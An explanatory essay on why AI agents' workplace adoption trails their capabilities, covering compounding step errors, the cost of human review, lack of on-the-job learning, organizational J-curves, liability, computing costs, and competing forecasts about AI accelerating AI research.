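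The most recent data don't show a crisis for graduates in general. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined US unemployment from June to August 2026, the months when new graduates usually have the most trouble finding work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not unusually high for the season, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate was not significantly higher than in earlier summers either. These results can be consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a less exposed occupation counts as employed.

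## Why deployment lags behind capability

The best public models can finish some software tasks that take a skilled person several days, yet AI assists only about 6% of American work hours. This is partly because models still make mistakes that people have to find, and don't learn a job the way a new employee does. Firms also have to reorganize their work, and the law and the price of computing hold back some uses. Researchers disagree about which cause matters most.

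### Small error rates over many steps

If mistakes go uncorrected, a task of *N* independent steps, each done right with probability *p*, succeeds with probability *p*^*N*. An agent that gets 95% of steps right successfully completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

Solving for *N* gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate *s*:

*N* = log *s* / log *p*

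| Steps the agent gets right | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that a small gain in accuracy on single steps can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. But an employer who needs a 90% success rate instead of 50% is limited to tasks less than a sixth as long, whatever the per-step accuracy.

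*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to METR's time horizons. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for a task, doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The evidence for a constant failure rate was only suggestive.

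The model breaks down when agents can recover from mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that can be on track, off track or past saving. Suppose that at each step an agent on track has a 3% chance of going wrong, and an agent off track has a 5% chance of failing for good. Its prospects then depend heavily on how often it gets back on track:

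| Chance of recovering at each step | Chance of not having failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 77% |

Agents often fail to recover from mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, mostly in software engineering and computer use. When an agent made a mistake, it still solved the task only 30.5% of the time. Mistakes also clustered. In software engineering, 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps after a correct one.

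Errors aren't independent, so the simple formula can be wrong in either direction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls the formula a useful null model and describes long runs as mostly either fine or "catastrophically derailed". *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks four times as long, the formula predicts 33%, but the model solved 22%. The three strongest models still solved at least 79% of the very long tasks.

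Accuracy can also fall during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third. The later steps may have been harder, but earlier errors also seem to lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put wrong outputs into a model's record of its own work, and its later accuracy fell.

Agents do much better when their environment gives them good feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests alerted them. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. Most of these runs used models older than today's best, so current agents probably do better. Still, the difference between the two fields helps explain why agents have spread furthest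 in programming.

Many companies keep agents on short tasks. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves a model's ability to do much longer tasks unused.

### The time it takes to check

The reasoning that helped explain the slowdown in METR's trial also shows when delegation pays. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and instructing an agent and reviewing its work takes 20. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the person redoes every failure, the expected time in minutes is

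20 + 60(1 − *p*)

This is less than 60 when *p* is above 1/3. If instruction and review take 50 minutes, *p* has to be above 5/6.

| Agent's success rate | With 20 minutes of instruction and review | With 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62 minutes | 92 minutes |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 90% | 26 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

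If a task takes an hour to do by hand and 50 minutes to explain to an agent and check, delegating it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the agent's success rate rose from 50% to 80%, a large gain on a benchmark. An agent that always succeeded would save only ten minutes, unless people came to trust it enough to review less.

The table assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. That is optimistic, since Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed runs in software and computer use ended on a step that looked correct by itself. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of failures, and each one that gets through costs ten hours later. With 20 minutes of instruction and review, the expected time becomes

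20 + (1 − *p*)(0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 600) = 20 + 222(1 − *p*)

The agent now has to succeed about 82% of the time, rather than 33%, to save any time. People make mistakes too, which lowers the required success rate somewhat. But human review is far from perfect. In one experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident in its work but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

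Better automatic checking would help. Six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs Rahman and colleagues gave them. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task did better. Using it to choose among several attempts by an agent raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, but raised it by only 2.4 points on SWE-bench.

An employer could also review less if it knew which tasks an agent was likely to get wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this predictability as a separate part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the severity of failures. It argues that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable.

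### Context and learning on the job

New employees also need instruction and review at first. A manager might spend 50 minutes on a newcomer's first report and five on the twentieth, which makes the early effort worthwhile. If an agent doesn't remember what it learned in earlier sessions, the manager has to spend 50 minutes on every report or write everything down.

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that large companies have not rebuilt their work around AI mainly because models do not retain what they learn from one session to the next. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending the student away and giving written notes to the next student. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated them about five out of ten, even at simple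 writing tasks. They improved as he corrected them during a session, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

Training a model separately for each skill isn't always practical. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to classify such images. Patel argued that the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way and has many other small tasks, and that nobody would build a training program for each one.

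These are anecdotes, but they fit the results on real work, where models often lacked knowledge that employees took for granted. Written guides help, as they did in the Bun rewrite, and agents can now keep notes and search their earlier work. Notes may be enough for facts and explicit rules, but they are less likely to convey the judgment of an editor who has spent months learning what a client likes.

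### Reorganizing the work

A new tool may save little until a firm reorganizes its work around it. Factories once ran on a central steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts carrying power to the machines. When owners adopted electricity, many at first just replaced the engine with a large motor. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts. This change often required a new building and new skills. *why i think ai take off is relatively slow* says electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and expects AI to be faster.

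Computers were slow to affect productivity too. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as the Solow paradox. Messer (2026) notes in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that US productivity growth did not clearly pick up for about another decade.

In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation they called the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work. The national accounts include the hours spent on these changes but mostly don't count the result as output, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later.

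Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For one year, ten of them redesign the work, so the firm makes 90 units and its measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28%, although the lasting gain over the original level is 15%.

Something similar may be happening with AI. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the company had gained. A workplace consultant told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. In its filing to go public, Anthropic listed organizations' "natural resistance to change" as an obstacle to its growth.

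The J-curve can be used to excuse almost any period of poor results, because a technology that never pays off looks the same at first. Firms that reorganized early should eventually pull ahead, and Messer cites a Census Bureau working paper that found the pattern among early industrial users of AI. But Peck also reports an analysis in which revenue per worker and profit margins stayed flat at large US companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Messer, who founded an AI company, expects the gains to show up in the statistics within five to eight years, so disappointing figures in 2027 would not show whether the J-curve applies to AI.

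### Law and liability

A rare but expensive error can outweigh a saving on every task. If an agent saves a bank $40 per task but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the bank loses an average of $60 per task, even though the agent is right 99.9% of the time.

Banks worry about hackers and about who pays if an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. The head of a consulting firm told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". The worry has some basis. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading models repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes when the earlier action was still being processed or a request arrived twice. Giving each action a unique identifier cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, so software engineers can fix part of the problem without waiting for better models.

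Some laws and professional rules require a person to do or approve certain work, even if a model can do it. Others require evidence that takes time to collect. An AI system might suggest a promising drug within days, but testing it in clinical trials still takes years.

Caution in deploying AI can be justified. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI adoption lags decades behind the technical frontier in fields where safety is critical. In one of its examples, a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. Caution also has drawbacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor have since criticized resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

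### The price and supply of computing

The earlier calculation left out the cost of the agent. At a wage of $60 an hour, doing the one-hour task by hand costs $60, and 20 minutes of instruction and review costs $20. If the agent's computing costs another $10, the success rate needed to break even rises from 33% to 50%, and if it costs $40, even an agent that always succeeds saves nothing.

At current prices, few employers could afford to use agents as heavily as AI companies do. If each of the roughly 160 million workers in the US used $2,400 of AI a day, as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, a year of 250 working days would cost $96 trillion, about three times the country's annual economic output. AI companies also lack the computing capacity to supply that much use.

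But price can't explain why the average executive uses AI for only an hour and a half a week, since a chatbot costs little or nothing. Price limits heavy use of agents more than light use of AI, and it should matter less as the cost of a given level of performance falls.

### If organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capability. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

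Medicine illustrates their reasoning. If clinical trials take most of the time needed to bring a drug to patients, finding candidate drugs ten times faster helps only a little. Someone has to find a faster way to test drugs, perhaps partly by simulation, and persuade regulators to accept it. Evidence from Denmark also supports this view, since workers there were far more likely to use chatbots where employers encouraged it, although the same models were available to all of them.

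In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this underestimates what future systems will be able to do. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make today's estimates of the obstacles irrelevant. A system that far surpassed human engineers might design better trials or simulations, but a drug's long-term effects would still take time to appear, and regulators could still refuse to accept a simulation.

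In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project all expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years. High test scores would therefore not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything top humans can within a decade. An earlier warning sign would be hospitals, banks and law firms handing whole jobs to agents within a year or two, with little change to their rules or organization.

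### If the models still lack something

In December 2025, Patel called slow diffusion a "cope", an excuse for models that lacked the abilities most jobs require. He noted that skilled immigrants can start contributing to a new economy almost at once, without anyone reorganizing it around them. He argued that an AI that could truly replace a remote worker should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy a version that had already proved itself instead of risking a bad hire. Since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, he reasoned, companies would pay AI developers trillions for such a system.

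OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion is still hundreds of times smaller than that wage bill. The models also fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, which suggests that they do lack something.

The immigrant comparison is incomplete, however, because immigrants fill jobs that employers designed for people, and the law already determines what they may sign and who is responsible for their mistakes. An agent with the same skills would not have that standing, and it might also be open to attacks that don't work on people. The electric motor was better than the steam engine well before most factories benefited from it. But a true substitute for a human worker might be able to redesign a factory, which an electric motor could not do.

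Patel's argument would look wrong if a model could learn a job over six months as well as a person, at a reasonable price, and most firms still took years to use it. He would also have been wrong about how much this kind of learning matters if firms automated many whole jobs before models could do it. Some of his predictions test his view of the models. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

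### If AI research can speed itself up

Capability may rise a great deal without wide deployment. An AI company can use its current models to improve its next ones without persuading any hospital or bank to change how it works. If each improvement speeds up the next, models could become far better while most firms are still working out how to use the current ones.

The best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI alone had raised the company's pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

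Whether the speedup compounds makes a large difference. At 1.7 times the old pace, what used to be a year's progress takes about seven months. If the pace stays there, the next year's worth takes another seven. But if each year's worth multiplies the pace by a further 1.7, the second takes just over four months and the third about two and a half. In this unrealistic calculation, the total time never exceeds about 17 months, however much progress it includes. Limits on computing power and human judgment would presumably stop the process at some point, but nobody knows how far it would get first.

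After METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By its definition, AI surpasses them when a company would rather depend entirely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without it. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

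This was a sudden change. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. METR's estimate was surprising enough to justify a large update, but a single estimate with such a wide range is a weak basis for predicting a date.

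Researchers also disagree about what AI can speed up. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research within a few years. That would make experiments much easier, but he doubts it would make the models fundamentally different. Kapoor and colleagues note that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading agents. Narayanan and Kapoor think further progress will depend on slow feedback from real use.

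Patel now mostly agrees with the third group, though his view of current models hasn't changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because, as he argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), AI research has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A critic replied that most of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure that captures general ability. Patel answered with a study he had commissioned, in which better training data explained more of the progress in text prediction since 2019 than better model designs did. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise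 in other fields.

If Patel is right, today's models could be poor substitutes for employees and still help build much better models. The forecast for 2027 would look doubtful if, a year from now, AI were writing nearly all the code at leading companies but people were still choosing the experiments and progress had stayed at about twice its old pace.
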